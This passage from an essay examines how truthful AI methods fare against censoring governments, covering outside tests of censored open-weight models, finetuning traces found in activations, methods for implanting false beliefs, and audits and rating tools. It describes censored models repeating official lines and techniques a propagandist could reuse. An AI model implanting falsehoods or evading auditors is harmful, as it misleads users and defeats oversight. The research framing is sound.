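The premise about adoption is the weakest of the four. A government that wants a chatbot to repeat its propaganda has no reason to train it through debate with a critic or to score it against accurate records. It can keep using filters, written rules and prompts. A better debate procedure would then make honest developers' models more truthful but leave the government's model unchanged.

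Alexander's conditions for a productive debate have the same limitation, because both people have to take part willingly. Someone who is sincerely mistaken may accept a fair test, but someone who is lying will usually avoid one.

Methods that constrain only the people who accept them can still do a lot of good, because well-meaning people make many mistakes. Forethought expects most of the risk of an AI takeover to come from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want one but underestimate the danger. If that is right, helping sincere decision-makers be accurate matters more than restraining liars. The estimate is one writer's judgment, and it applies less well to censorship, because a censor's falsehoods are deliberate.

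The truth constraint in the conspiracy experiments did not significantly weaken the debunking. Honest users and developers may therefore also lose little persuasive power by accepting such a constraint, at least on subjects where they are right.

#### What outsiders can do without permission

A developer who rejects honesty can't always stop other people from testing for it. Casademunt and colleagues studied censored models from Chinese companies that had released the weights, so anyone could examine them. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were false, it did almost as well as an uncensored one. They could also give the model a transcript in which a censored AI gives the official line, and let it write the reply of an "unbiased AI". The most effective methods for drawing out true answers also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

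Several of these methods require testers to control text that the model receives but users don't normally see. A company that offers its model only through its own website can deny testers that control, block suspicious questions, or cut off a tester's account.

Training can also leave evidence inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes signs of training on a narrow subject that appear when researchers compare a model's internal state before and after that training. The subjects included false claims, such as that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban they in fact rejected. An outside auditor needs both versions of the model to make this comparison, and a censor may release only the finished one.

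Not every rule that sounds honest helps. A regulator might require developers to label invented training documents as false, hoping the model would disbelieve them. But the labels Slocum and colleagues tried weakened the model's belief only in blatant falsehoods, and it still absorbed the plausible ones.

Auditors may need symmetric tools too. To test a lie detector, they need models whose false beliefs they already know. Sutradhar and Roger developed a method for making a model believe whatever its prompt states. They offered it as a quick way to produce such models, because it needs only one round of training rather than one for each falsehood. A propagandist could use the same method, but a rule against all work on symmetric methods would also hold back some work on lie detection.

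#### When refusing becomes costly

A liar may come under pressure to accept a test if honest rivals pass it. Users could distrust a chatbot whose developer refuses an independent test that its competitors have taken, much as Milgrom's buyer distrusts a silent salesman. But experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that many people won't draw this conclusion until they get repeated feedback.

Other tools don't need the liar's cooperation. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a browser feature that rates public figures on whether their factual claims matched the sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. Assessing one person's record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result. People can't opt out of being rated, but unreliable people will have a reason to discredit the ratings or set up rival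 tools.

Forethought hopes that such tools could move a society from one where lying is normal and goes unpunished to one where honesty is usually the best policy. Most people won't look for the tools, so their makers may have to build them into social media and browsers, or supply them to journalists and other experts who pass on the results. Building them into platforms lets the platforms' owners block them. A government that controls the platforms and bans foreign models can keep its citizens from seeing the ratings, so the problem of getting the tools to people remains unsolved where censorship is strictest.

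### Changing who holds the methods

Ball and Hackemann propose audits, competition and public awareness, which leave the methods unchanged and act instead on the people who control and use them. This makes sense if target-agnostic methods are unavoidable, and they probably are, because developers need some way to make a model follow rules.

Suppose ten organisations use the same content classifier, nine to block instructions for making weapons and one to block criticism of the government. Halving the classifier's error rate improves nine useful filters and one harmful one. The harm from the tenth could outweigh the benefit from the other nine if that organisation controls what a whole country reads. Ball and Hackemann's remedies aim to reduce that harm, which would make research on the classifier safer. Researchers have less need to weigh harm against benefit when a method is asymmetric,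 because a user with bad aims gains less from it.

Ball and Hackemann first propose that developers publish their training methods and data, or at least show them to independent auditors. This fails if a developer is beyond the reach of the law or the state is the censor, so they also want tests that can be run without the developer's help. Existing censorship tests concentrate on narrow subjects such as China or historical figures, and many political bias tests measure only left against right. Ball and Hackemann want tests that cover political systems around the world and also measure support for authoritarian rule.

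They value competition because they doubt that any single model can be neutral. If several independent models exist, users can compare their answers and stop using one that hides information. Competition helps with legitimacy even when nobody knows which answer is true, but it doesn't ensure that the most truthful model wins, since people may prefer one that agrees with them. Competition can also spread censorship, because a company that wants to sell in China has to follow Chinese rules and may apply them to all its users to avoid paying for a separate version.

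They recommend teaching the public to recognise misleading information, and cite evidence that even fairly short lessons help. They also ask researchers to be more open about how others could misuse their work. Many conferences already require a statement of a paper's likely effects on society, but one analysis of such statements from 2020 found that most authors engaged with the question only superficially. These statements take little effort to write, and there is no sign that they change what a censor can do.

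Audits depend as much as training does on who judges the answers, and a government could publish a test on which its own chatbot gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to prefer detection methods that outsiders can run themselves. A censor can refuse to use these methods on its own model, but it has to work much harder to stop others from using them.
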